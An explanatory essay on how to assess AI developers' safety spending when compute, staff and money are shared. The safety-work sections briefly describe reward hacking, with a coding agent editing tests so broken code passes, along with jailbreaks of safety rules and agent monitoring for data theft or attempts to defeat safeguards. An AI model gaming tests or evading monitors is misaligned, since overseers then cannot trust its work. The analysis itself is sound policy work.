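# How to assess an AI developer's safety resources when compute, staff and money are shared across products

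## What safety resources are and why sharing makes them hard to see

Safety resources are the compute, staff time and money that a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) uses to find, reduce or guard against harm from its AI systems. The harm may come from a person who misuses a system, for instance to break into computer networks, or from a system that acts against the wishes of the people running it. Safety work includes testing models before release, building filters that catch dangerous requests, monitoring AI agents while they act, and basic research into why models behave as they do. The amount a developer puts into this work is worth knowing, because a developer that puts in almost nothing is unlikely to get much protection. But greater resources don't guarantee greater safety, since expensive research can fail and a cheap idea sometimes does more good than an expensive programme.

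It is also hard to find out, partly because of secrecy and partly because frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, do not run a separate business for each product. Anthropic is a good example because it published a long prospectus in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. Its Claude models, the trained systems behind its products, come in four tiers (Fable, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku). According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, the same family powers a chatbot, a coding agent and an agent for businesses. These products all share the same chips, research staff and money, so there may be no exact answer, even inside the company, to how much safety work goes into the coding agent alone.

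### One pool of chips

In everyday industry use, compute means the specialised chips, data centres and power that a company needs to train models and run them for customers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* explains the word in roughly this way. A narrower definition helps in an assessment, so compute here means the computing power of AI chips, measured in chip time, which is the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run. A hundred chips running for ten hours make a thousand chip-hours.

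Chips differ in power, so analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, which express a mixed stock as a number of Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic probably had more than a million. Running all of OpenAI's chips for a full day would provide about 41 million H100-equivalent hours. The conversion uses the chips' peak specifications, but real performance varies with the job.

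Developers use this chip time for training and inference. Training builds a model by processing very large amounts of data and adjusting the model's internal numbers until it does its tasks well. Inference is running the trained model, as happens each time it answers a user's question.

Chip time can also be divided by purpose. Developers use research compute to develop and study models, and serving compute to run them for customers. Research compute includes inference as well as training, so this division differs from the one between training and inference. When a safety team asks an unreleased model thousands of questions to test whether it would help with a biological weapon, the chips are doing inference, but the time counts as research compute.

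Serving also includes safety work. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters against universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safety rules in many different cases. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (Askayo, 2026) summarises the company's early evaluation, in which the filters cut the success rate of such attacks from 86% to 4.4% but required a meaningful amount of extra compute. When filters like these check live traffic, part of the safety effort is included in the cost of serving customers, and an outsider who looks only at research would miss it.

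Anthropic's prospectus describes compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The company does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving. The pool contains four families of chips, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*, a summary of reporting by Fortune, describes software Anthropic has written to distribute work across all four.

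Google and Meta share compute even more widely, because each parent company has large uses for AI chips outside its frontier laboratory. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers and also runs Google's own Gemini models for enterprises. Google's laboratory, DeepMind, shares the other half with internal uses such as content recommendation. Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind's work uses slightly under half of the total, so the size of the pool that DeepMind's safety teams draw from is itself an estimate.

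### One staff and one treasury

Research staff are shared less visibly, through the methods they develop. If a researcher spends a month finding a better way to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, the company will normally use that method in later models and in every product built on them. That month of work therefore doesn't belong to any one product.

The same is true of research that makes models more capable. Anthropic uses the term "compute multipliers" for research gains that let it do more with the same chips. It believes each new one adds to the effect of those before it, according to a passage quoted on the weblog of software developer Willison (2026). Gains that build on each other this way are very hard to assign to a single model. Total headcount doesn't help much either. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to the filing cited in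 *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the writer Zvi, but that figure covers everyone from sales staff to safety researchers.

Money is the simplest case. Investors put capital into the company, and the company decides where it goes. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), offers shares in the company as a whole, so nobody can buy a stake in the chatbot alone. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion from investors by the end of June 2026, according to a figure Zvi quotes. Revenue from the coding agent can pay for a safety experiment on an unreleased model, and money from an investor who cares mainly about safety may fund a sales team.

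Sharing matters more when resources are scarce. Anthropic says in the prospectus that it has consistently worked in conditions where "customer demand exceeds available compute", so an hour of chip time that goes to a safety experiment is an hour the company could probably have sold or used to train its next model. The Indian Express, drawing on a draft of the prospectus that Reuters reviewed in September 2026, reported that Anthropic acknowledged that safety research competes with model development for finite compute, money and skilled researchers. The draft did not disclose how much Anthropic had spent on safety research, and the returns on that spending were unclear. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, a Swedish article on the same draft, adds that Anthropic called its safety work resource-intensive.

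When demand exceeds a limited pool of resources, giving more to one use leaves less for the others, at least until new capacity arrives. This hardly depends on the prospectus's exact wording, which can only show so much. It reached the public as a journalist's paraphrase of a draft, and companies list every risk their lawyers can think of in the risk section.

### Why a label does not fix the total

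Economists call a resource fungible when its owner can easily move it from one use to another. Labeling part of it for one purpose therefore doesn't determine the total amount that goes to that purpose. Money is the standard example. If a parent gives a student $100 "for books", the student may buy only the books they would have bought anyway and spend $100 of their own savings on something else.

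The same thing can happen with compute. For example, a lab could label ten units of compute as safety work for product A and withdraw ten units from its general safety research in the same month.

| Units of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work for product A | 0 | 10 |
| General safety research | 30 | 20 |
| All safety work | 30 | 30 |

The lab can now truthfully announce that it has devoted ten units to the safety of product A. It can repeat this in the system card, the document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. A reader who sees only product A will conclude that safety work has grown, although the total has not changed. This kind of offset is called displacement, and it matters most when a developer has made a public pledge. It can happen without anyone intending to mislead. For example, a manager facing a close release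 date may have borrowed the nearest qualified team.

The opposite error is also possible. Suppose the lab moves the ten units back out of product A and into a monitoring method that protects everything it sells. The figure for product A falls to zero, but its users may be safer than before. A product-level disclosure, which is information about one model or product, can therefore be accurate but misleading. To learn about the total, an assessor needs group-level indicators, which are measures that cover the whole company and its affiliates.

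### Where resources do not move freely

Not everything in an AI company is interchangeable. Several things slow the movement of resources, and an assessor who ignores them will blame a developer for not doing what it could not have done in the time available.

Contracts are the best-documented limit. Anthropic has agreed to pay Google at least $114.5 billion for computing capacity between April 2026 and July 2033, and Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic owes the minimum whether or not it uses the chips. The Indian Express reports that about 80% of the commitments in the September draft were either non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Anthropic cannot spend money committed this way on salaries for safety researchers. Some deals are looser. For example, Anthropic can leave its agreement with SpaceXAI on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027.

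These contracts stop a company from turning its chips back into cash, but they do little to stop it from moving a chip from serving customers to testing a model for dangerous behaviour. The terms that Tom's Hardware lists cover payment, delivery and termination, and none of them reserves the chips for a particular kind of work. Long-term contracts are therefore a weak reason for a developer to give for a small safety share.

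Getting additional chips is slower. Anthropic buys much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and pays a premium when it runs short. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the amended prospectus of November 2026, in which the company says that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. A safety team that needs more compute next week will mostly have to take it from another team. The type of chip can also matter, regardless of the coordination software. Willison recalls an earlier Anthropic report on three faults in its service that described bugs affecting only the models running on Google's chips.

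People are harder to reassign than chips. A specialist in biological weapons cannot take over from someone who studies the internal workings of neural networks, and a good product engineer who transfers to a safety team may need months before contributing much. A company that doubles its safety budget will therefore probably not double its safety research within two months.

Some knowledge applies to only one model. If testers spend weeks collecting prompts that break one model's safeguards, some of those prompts will not work on its successor, which will have weaknesses of its own. The testers' general skill carries over, but the developer has to pay for much of the testing again with each release.

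Most of these limits weaken with time. Within a week a developer can do little more than reassign chips it already has. Within a year or two it can hire and train people, sign new contracts and let some old ones lapse. So circumstances may explain why safety resources are low in one quarter, but if they stay low for two years, it seems reasonable to treat that as a choice.

### Who needs the assessment, and how it proceeds

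Regulators need this assessment because they cannot tell from the documents they receive about a single release whether the developer can sustain the same care for the next one. Investors pay for safety work with uncertain returns and bear part of the cost of a serious accident. Employees may use the assessment to decide whether to stay. Dagens PS reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned on September 8, 2026, writing that AI companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Business customers depend on shared teams to find and fix faults in the products they buy. Members of the public are exposed to the risks whether or not they use the products, and they have the least access to information.

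Anthropic has accepted at least part of this case. In its September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company argued that the public needs more information. It also published figures on how it allocates compute, among other things. According to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, the company's figures included the share of research compute used for safety in one sample week, which was about 6%. This figure is a start, but its meaning depends on what Anthropic counted as research, what it counted as safety, and what the company was doing that week.

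Before measuring anything, an assessor therefore has to define which subsidiaries, partners and affiliates count as part of the developer, and which work counts as safety work. The second definition has to cover work that also improves the product. The assessor can then read what the developer publishes about individual models, which reveals little about the developer as a whole, before measuring the safety share of compute, counting the safety staff and studying the financial statements. Some costs will serve both safety and products, so the assessor needs a defensible way to divide them. If the developer has pledged resources to safety, the assessor checks whether it delivered them and whether they added to the total. Nearly all of these figures come from the developer, so someone independent should verify them before the assessor combines them into a judgement.

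## Setting the boundary of the developer being assessed

An assessor sets the boundary of a developer by choosing which legal entities, chips and time period to count. These choices can change the result as much as a real change in safety work. The same boundary must apply to the safety total and to the overall total it is divided by.

Suppose a technology group owns an AI lab that uses 100 units of compute, 5 of them for safety. The rest of the group uses another 100 units on systems that recommend posts and advertisements, including 3 to check those systems for harm.

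| Safety compute counted | Total compute counted | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Lab, 5 | Lab, 100 | 5% |
| Group, 8 | Group, 200 | 4% |
| Group, 8 | Lab, 100 | 8% |
| Lab, 5 | Group, 200 | 2.5% |

Both 5% and 4% are valid answers to slightly different questions. The other two figures are mistakes, and a developer that wanted to look good would be tempted to report the 8%.

The period matters because these companies grow quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's computing capacity, measured in electrical power, rose from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 gigawatts a year later. If its safety work used an average of 0.05 gigawatts during 2025 (an invented figure), that would be 4% of the average of the two year-end capacities, but only 2.6% of the capacity at the end of 2025.

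### Why the company and not the model

An assessor could avoid some of these choices by judging each model separately. The fullest case for looking at the company instead comes from a debate about law. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, that rules for the most powerful AI should apply to large developers, whichever models they build.

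They mainly criticise compute thresholds. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Such thresholds had advantages. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued that training compute closely tracks capability for a given type of model and is fairly easy to measure, and that a threshold spares small developers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that when progress came mainly from larger pretraining runs, in which a model learns from a huge body of data, regulators could see who was scaling up and roughly predict the results.

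Then in September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model whose answers improve when it gets more computing time to work on a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding, although Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. They also say training compute is hard to define. For example, it is unclear whether to count the compute used to generate artificial training data, or a run that fails and restarts. An assessor trying to work out the safety share of a single model would face the same questions.

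They also argue that some risks belong to no particular model. A company may let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Two models may be more dangerous together than separately, for example if one is a capable agent and the other knows more about biological weapons. An assessment of one model would probably miss the resources that guard against these risks, because they protect the whole company.

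Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would cover any entity that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration. A covered developer might have to report regularly on new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in all its systems, so the duty to report would not depend on whether a model counts as "new".

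One objection is that a developer could split its spending among several subsidiaries to keep each below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has tools for this, such as the tests of common control in banking regulation, and that with so few frontier developers an attempt would be obvious. Their reply seems right for deliberate evasion, but it helps less with a large company that mixes AI research with other work for ordinary reasons, because somebody still has to decide which research counts towards the billion.

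A more serious objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies that spend far less. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and admit that they have no very good answer for those companies, but they think rules for the leading companies would still be necessary because new risks will tend to appear there first. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, prefers to define frontier models by their capabilities, with the government keeping the definition up to date. This could cover a small company with a dangerous model. However, Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if the law applies only once a developer finds a dangerous capability, the developer has a reason not to look for one.

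The argument is about whom the law should cover, so it supports measuring the whole company but doesn't settle which entities belong to it. Ball and Ramakrishnan refer to "closely related groups of entities", and some state laws count the revenue of affiliates. An assessor could also sensibly start from common control, including every entity under the same control that trains, runs or protects the AI models and listing the other entities under that control separately.

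### Counting chips by who uses them

An assessment of priorities should attribute compute to the developer that uses it, because that developer decides whether to use a chip to run safety experiments or serve customers. Counting owned chips would make OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, look tiny, because they own very little of the hardware they use. It would also credit Google with chips that it rents to Anthropic.

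Epoch AI, a research group, follows this principle in its estimates for the end of 2025. The interval should contain the true figure with 90% probability.

| Developer | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
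| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how many chips OpenAI has by converting the power capacity the company has disclosed into chips, using the mix Nvidia was selling at the time. Epoch thinks it about 90% likely that the disclosed power covers only computing equipment. If it also covers cooling and other overheads, OpenAI has fewer chips than estimated. A separate estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, which is close to the power-based estimate.

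The evidence for Anthropic's capacity is weaker. It rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing that year. Epoch AI suggests several explanations, including cheaper chips and growth late in the year, but doesn't choose between them.

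For each developer, a computer program draws a value for every uncertain input, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The interval comes from the spread of the results, so it is only as good as the researchers' guesses about the inputs. A wide interval also makes the developer's safety share uncertain. If DeepMind used 50,000 H100-equivalents for safety (again an invented figure), its safety share would be 2% at the top of Epoch AI's interval and 5% at the bottom.

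Epoch AI also counts chips available to a developer, including idle ones. An assessor with access to the developer's records should replace these estimates with the chip time actually used.

### Four company structures

Anthropic is the simplest case because the lab and the company are nearly the same. The difficulty is whether to count the chips that serve customers who buy access to Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Epoch AI counts them as Anthropic's because Anthropic pays for them and books all the revenue. They made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Anthropic may not be able to move these chips to research, which a company total doesn't show, but excluding them would leave out any safeguards that run on these customers' traffic.

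Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are labs inside much larger companies. Epoch AI reaches its figure of slightly under half for DeepMind by adding up the lab's share of Google's cloud compute and its share of the rest:

0.50 × 35% + 0.50 × 57% = 46%

Google had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, which gives DeepMind nearly 1.6 million. Only the 50% figure comes from Google. The 35% and 57% figures are largely guesswork, and DeepMind's overall share could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds.

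A total for Alphabet, Google's parent, obscures DeepMind's priorities because it also includes cloud rentals and advertising. Alphabet's accounts don't separate these activities cleanly either. The company reported $16.76 billion in 2025 for "Alphabet-level activities", which are mostly shared AI research but also include philanthropy and some legal costs. A total for DeepMind alone is too narrow, because it leaves out any safety work that Google's cloud or search teams do on the Gemini models in their products.

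Meta's AI lab shares resources with the company's recommendation systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see. Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business. Epoch AI estimates that the lab has about half of the company's working chips, with a range of 33% to 81%, but calls the estimate "vibe-sy". Compared with Meta's total resources, a safety programme for frontier models would look small even if the lab took it seriously. But counting only the lab's resources would omit work on the risks of recommendation systems, which reach far more people than an unreleased model does.

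SpaceXAI is harder, because its boundary has moved several times. SpaceX acquired the lab, then called xAI, and reports it in an "AI" segment together with the social network X. The segment's $1.2 billion of research and development spending in 2024 includes work on X, so it overstates what the lab alone spent. By mid-2026 SpaceX's Colossus data centres near Memphis held about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, but SpaceX had rented all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, leaving SpaceXAI with around 1.1 million. A group total would include chips that Anthropic may be using for its own safety tests.

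A total for SpaceXAI alone would leave out Cursor, which SpaceX bought in 2026 and whose team now develops models jointly with the lab. Epoch AI plans to group the two, which also seems right for a safety assessment. If an acquisition happens partway through a period, the assessor should calculate the share separately before and after it, since otherwise the purchase could look like a change in safety policy.

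Taylor (2025), writing as chair of OpenAI's board in *Built to benefit everyone*, said that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation remains in control of the for-profit company. A total for the whole group mixes the company's safety work with grants for disease research and community projects. A total for the company alone leaves out the Foundation's grants for AI safety. It may also leave out Microsoft's use of OpenAI models in its own products, which could take up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's own fleet. There is a good case for excluding this compute because, unlike Anthropic, OpenAI did not pay for it, and OpenAI has received no share of the revenue since April 2026.

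### Foundation money and grants to outside researchers

The Foundation's money could matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on which figure an assessor uses.

| OpenAI Foundation | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Assets at the end of 2025 | About $167 billion | Almost entirely equity and share rights in OpenAI |
| Pledge of October 2025, no time frame | $25 billion | Health and AI resilience |
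| Pledge of March 2026, for the next year | At least $1 billion | All programmes |
| Grants awarded in 2025 | About $41 million | Mostly community organisations |
| Grants awarded in 2024 | $7.6 million | Various, including AI safety |

The asset figure and the 2025 grants come from a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), and the pledges come from WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*. Spending has since increased. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* reported in December 2026 that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars.

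Only part of this is for safety. Observer identifies two safety grants in 2024, totalling $1.95 million. In 2025 nearly all the money went to 208 community organisations, for purposes that WTOP lists as AI literacy, civic life and economic opportunity. Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* (2026) that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants. These cover biological threats, cybersecurity, young people and AI model safety, but he gave no separate amount for model safety.

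One argument for including the Foundation is that, if the same board controls both it and the company, excluding it penalises OpenAI for paying for safety work through one entity rather than the other. Another is that the Foundation's wealth comes from shares in the company, which might otherwise have belonged to investors. A third is that some safety work is better done outside the company. Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who now leads the Foundation's resilience programme, argues that independent institutions should evaluate models.

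But a grant from the Foundation gives the company's own safety teams no additional chips or staff. OpenAI has said that developers are uniquely placed to do research that needs advanced models and large-scale computing, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The company could also cut its internal safety work and point to the Foundation's grants instead. Including the Foundation would make comparisons between developers harder too, since most of its programmes have no equivalent in a typical lab's budget.

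The case against including the Foundation is stronger when the assessment covers how a company runs its own systems. An assessor should leave the Foundation out of the company's total and show its spending on model safety on a separate line, counting only money paid, not money pledged. Adding a full billion dollars a year to the safety total could noticeably change the result, since it would equal 2% of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026.

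Grants that the company makes from its own treasury do belong in its total, though again on a separate line, because it could have spent that money on anything else. OpenAI's $7.5 million went to The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute created for research on making AI systems act as intended. The grant equals less than 0.05% of OpenAI's cloud spending in 2025. Google, Microsoft and Meta also pay for outside research (Campus Technology, *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research*, 2026), and the same rule should apply to them.

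Joint funds make double counting easy. The British government's release, DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, gives OpenAI's contribution as £5.6 million, the same $7.5 million converted to pounds. The whole fund has £27 million, and its backers include Anthropic, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. Each company should count only what it paid. The same applies to the AI Safety Fund, a pool of over $10 million. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among its supporters, along with several philanthropies. If all four companies claimed the full $10 million, their contributions would appear to total $40 million.

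Gifts of a company's own products need more care. In September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion to help defend essential services against cyberattacks, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* describes this as subsidised access to its tools, training and technical support. The cost to OpenAI may be well below $1 billion. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers outside researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for Tinker, one of the lab's own products. The chip time researchers use with such credits may already be in the developer's compute total. If so, the assessor should count it only there and leave the price of the credits out of the money total.

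## Deciding which work counts as safety work

Within the company, an assessor still has to separate safety work from other work, and there is no accepted standard for doing so. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, which tracks trends in AI research, had to write its own definition of AI safety research because it found no authoritative journal and no single category for the subject in the leading research repositories. Two developers with identical projects could therefore report very different shares of safety work, and each could defend its figure.

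Most disputes concern dual-purpose work, which advances both safety and a model's capability or commercial value. Nearly every kind of safety work includes some.

### Eight kinds of work

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend and stay responsive to human oversight. A model that does what people intend is also easier to sell. The online essay *Defining alignment research* gives the example of critics, models that look for mistakes in other models' output. In one experiment, critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that reviewers had rated flawless. Critics may help people supervise work they can't check unaided, but a developer can also use them to clean its data and train a more capable model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, thought even its theoretical work on the nature of agents might advance capabilities, so it was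 secretive about that work.

Anthropic describes interpretability, the study of how models work internally, as a foundation for AI safety. A developer that understands a model's internal activity may, for instance, detect deception that isn't visible in the model's answers. The same understanding can also improve performance, for example through activation steering, in which researchers change a model's internal signals while it runs.

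Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, break into computer networks or do other serious damage. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, for example, studies what new models mean for cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems. The case for counting these tests as safety work is fairly strong, because they add little to the model itself. But a test of hacking also measures a skill that security companies pay for, and a developer could use the same test to guide training.

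Misuse classifiers, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filter dangerous requests and answers, and they rarely make a model more capable. But companies filter for many reasons. A filter that blocks instructions for making nerve gas clearly counts as safety work, unlike one that stops a shop's chatbot from recommending a competitor. A filter for copyrighted song lyrics is somewhere in between, since it mainly protects the developer from lawsuits.

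Developers also monitor the AI agents that write code and run experiments in-house. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system the company expanded after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token, a small piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute to check the agent's actions and reasoning for signs of data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards. In the most serious cases the system pages staff, who should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

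OpenAI estimates that its new safety monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it covers. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company did not say how much of its total compute it monitors, so outsiders can't use the 20% to calculate the share of its compute that goes to safety. Some people would count monitoring as part of running risky agents rather than as safety work. A developer that doubles the number of agents building its next model will roughly double its monitoring compute, and may look more committed to safety when it is only doing more capability work. An assessor should probably still count monitoring as safety work, because the developer could have left the agents unmonitored, but should list it separately.

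Information security is also hard to classify, because it can prevent misuse of a model, but every software company uses it to protect trade secrets. OpenAI responded to the hacking skills of Astra, then an unreleased model, by isolating test environments, restricting network access and strengthening protection for the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without its safeguards. It seems reasonable to count measures that contain a model or protect the weights of a dangerous one, and to leave out the security of laptops and payroll.

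Policy work, such as advising governments and writing the company's own safety rules, uses staff but almost no compute. A policy team may both help draft a law on testing and lobby against a costly liability rule, so counting the whole team as safety staff would be too generous. Research on society can also be hard to classify. Anthropic has an Economic Research team that studies how AI affects work and productivity. Whether this counts as safety work depends on whether the assessor treats lost jobs as a harm from AI systems.

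Training that makes a model both safer and more useful is the hardest work to classify. Much of it uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI has improved the reward models that score its systems' behaviour so that they discourage unsafe actions, and it trains models to be more honest about what they have done. It also tries to reduce reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without achieving the intended result. For example, a coding agent might edit the tests so that its broken program passes. Training the agent not to do this makes it both safer and better at programming, and the same computing time produces both benefits.

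### Four tests for a borderline project

The easiest test is to count a project as safety work if its proposal says it is meant to reduce harm, but this test can misclassify projects. A comment on *Defining alignment research* gives the example of a team that designs a training run for a new frontier model so that alignment researchers can study the result. The run would count as alignment research, although few projects advance capability more. The test would also exclude interpretability work that later turns out to prevent harm if the researcher simply wanted to understand neural networks. And staff who know how the company counts projects can learn to write proposals that pass.

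Under a counterfactual test, a project doesn't count as safety work if the developer would have run it even if nobody worried about harm. The assessor has to set aside the concerns of customers and regulators as well as the developer's own. For example, a developer might say it monitors an agent for commercial reasons, because a bank won't buy the agent without monitoring, but the bank is asking for monitoring because it worries about harm. The assessor can only guess what the developer would have done without any of these concerns.

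Under a capability test, the assessor examines whether a project also speeds up the development of more capable AI, whatever the motives behind it. But the effects of research are hard to predict, and *Defining alignment research* adds that alignment researchers disagree about which effects are good or bad because they disagree about which dangers are likely. Almost any research helps capability a little, so the assessor also needs a threshold for how large an effect counts.

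The release test counts work that the developer must finish before releasing a model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risks, and a model at the "Critical" level needs safeguards even during development. This work is fairly easy to find because somebody has to approve the release. But the test excludes long-term research that no current release depends on. The developer also sets the release conditions, so it can widen or narrow what counts as safety work.

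When work is classified by its stated purpose, training a model to follow instructions may or may not count as safety work. After pretraining alone, a model mostly continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers then train it on examples and ratings of good answers until it does what users ask. This training counts as safety work if the alignment team proposed it to make models do what people intend, but not if the product team proposed the same training to make the chatbot useful.

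Training a chatbot to follow instructions fails the counterfactual test, whoever proposed it, because few customers would pay for a chatbot that ignores their requests. The training also makes the model better at most of the tasks people give it, so it is dual-purpose at best under the capability test. Yet it passes the release test, because no developer would release a chatbot without it. An assessor who accepts only the release conditions in the company's safety policy would count much less of this training, perhaps just the part that teaches the model to refuse dangerous instructions.

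Other projects give more consistent answers.

| Test | Following instructions | Filter for weapons requests | Interpretability done from curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Depends on who proposed it | Counts | Does not count |
| Counterfactual | Does not count | Counts | Probably does not count |
| Capability | Dual-purpose | Counts | Uncertain |
| Release | Counts, unless only safety conditions matter | Counts | Does not count |

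The counterfactual test comes closest to measuring what an assessor wants to know: how much the developer gives up for safety. But only insiders can apply it with any confidence, and they have an interest in the answer. The capability test is more practical for sorting projects because an outside expert with access to the work can apply it. It must also require that the project reduce some identifiable harm. Otherwise, any work that doesn't advance capabilities, such as running the staff canteen, would count as pure safety work.

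### A definition of capability work

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, develop a strict version of the capability test. They want laws or voluntary commitments to restrict the compute that companies use to improve AI capabilities, and a restriction like this needs a standard definition of the work it covers. They set three aims for the definition:

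- Substantially restricting the compute for capabilities activities should substantially slow AI progress.
- This should remain true even if companies adjust or relabel their work to escape the restriction.
- The definition should be fairly simple to apply, so that reasonable experts largely agree on how to classify an activity.

They point out that a very simple definition, which counts everything an AI company does as capability work, would meet all three. They think a more complicated one may still be worth having, because it would let companies use their remaining compute to improve safety and would leave room for outside access to models, which spreads power and information about what the models can do. The definition therefore excludes some categories from the capability total, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development".

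In doubtful cases, Westover and Sheffield would much rather count a harmless activity as capability work than miss one that speeds up AI. They also treat activities that need little compute as negligible, however the definition classifies them.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, similarly classify any compute with a positive effect on capabilities as capability compute, even if the work also helps safety. This covers experiments to improve algorithms and data, the generation and filtering of data, the training of more capable models, and any internal use of models for these purposes. They admit that a crisp definition is hard to give, but think the exact wording matters little as long as a company cannot use its supposedly non-capability compute to greatly improve capabilities. They would also have developers publish descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capability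 projects, chosen at random in proportion to the compute each used, so that outsiders could see what the company had put in the category.

The preference for over-counting capability work makes sense for a cap on that work, because a company will exploit any gap. It is less suitable for measuring safety effort, because instruction training, critics and the work against reward hacking would probably all count as capability work. A developer that put most of its safety effort into such projects would then seem to be doing almost no safety work. If the cap were tight, those projects would also compete with pure capability work for room under it, and a company might drop them.

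Westover and Sheffield acknowledge that the boundaries are too fuzzy for any classification to track perfectly whether an activity improves capabilities. They suggest that if the definition proves difficult to apply, regulators could drop the exception for narrow safety activities, the exception for narrow product development, or both. Without the safety exception, an assessor could no longer use the definition to work out what share of resources goes to safety.

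Even with both exceptions, subtracting capability work from the total leaves product development as well as safety work. Ignoring low-compute activities does little harm to a compute cap, but it would remove policy work and most theoretical research from an assessment of safety resources. An assessor can use the definition to decide what to exclude from the narrow measure, but needs a separate list of what to include.

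### Publishing the work instead of classifying it

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a way to avoid much of this sorting. The group expects most research to mix safety and capability, and thinks a regulator would struggle to separate them because the developer knows far more about the work. The group would instead require developers to use a minimum share of their compute for safety research and publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. A developer could still use this compute for capability research, but it would have little reason to, because it would pay for all of the research and share the benefit with every competitor.

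A drawback of the proposal is that a developer required to publish everything may keep its best production code out of safety experiments, which will then reveal less about the systems it actually runs. Tan, who writes about alignment research, suggested in May 2026 that AI labs probably hold alignment science they can never publish because it is too close to commercial secrets, such as their post-training methods. If so, counting only published work would miss some of the most relevant dual-purpose research.

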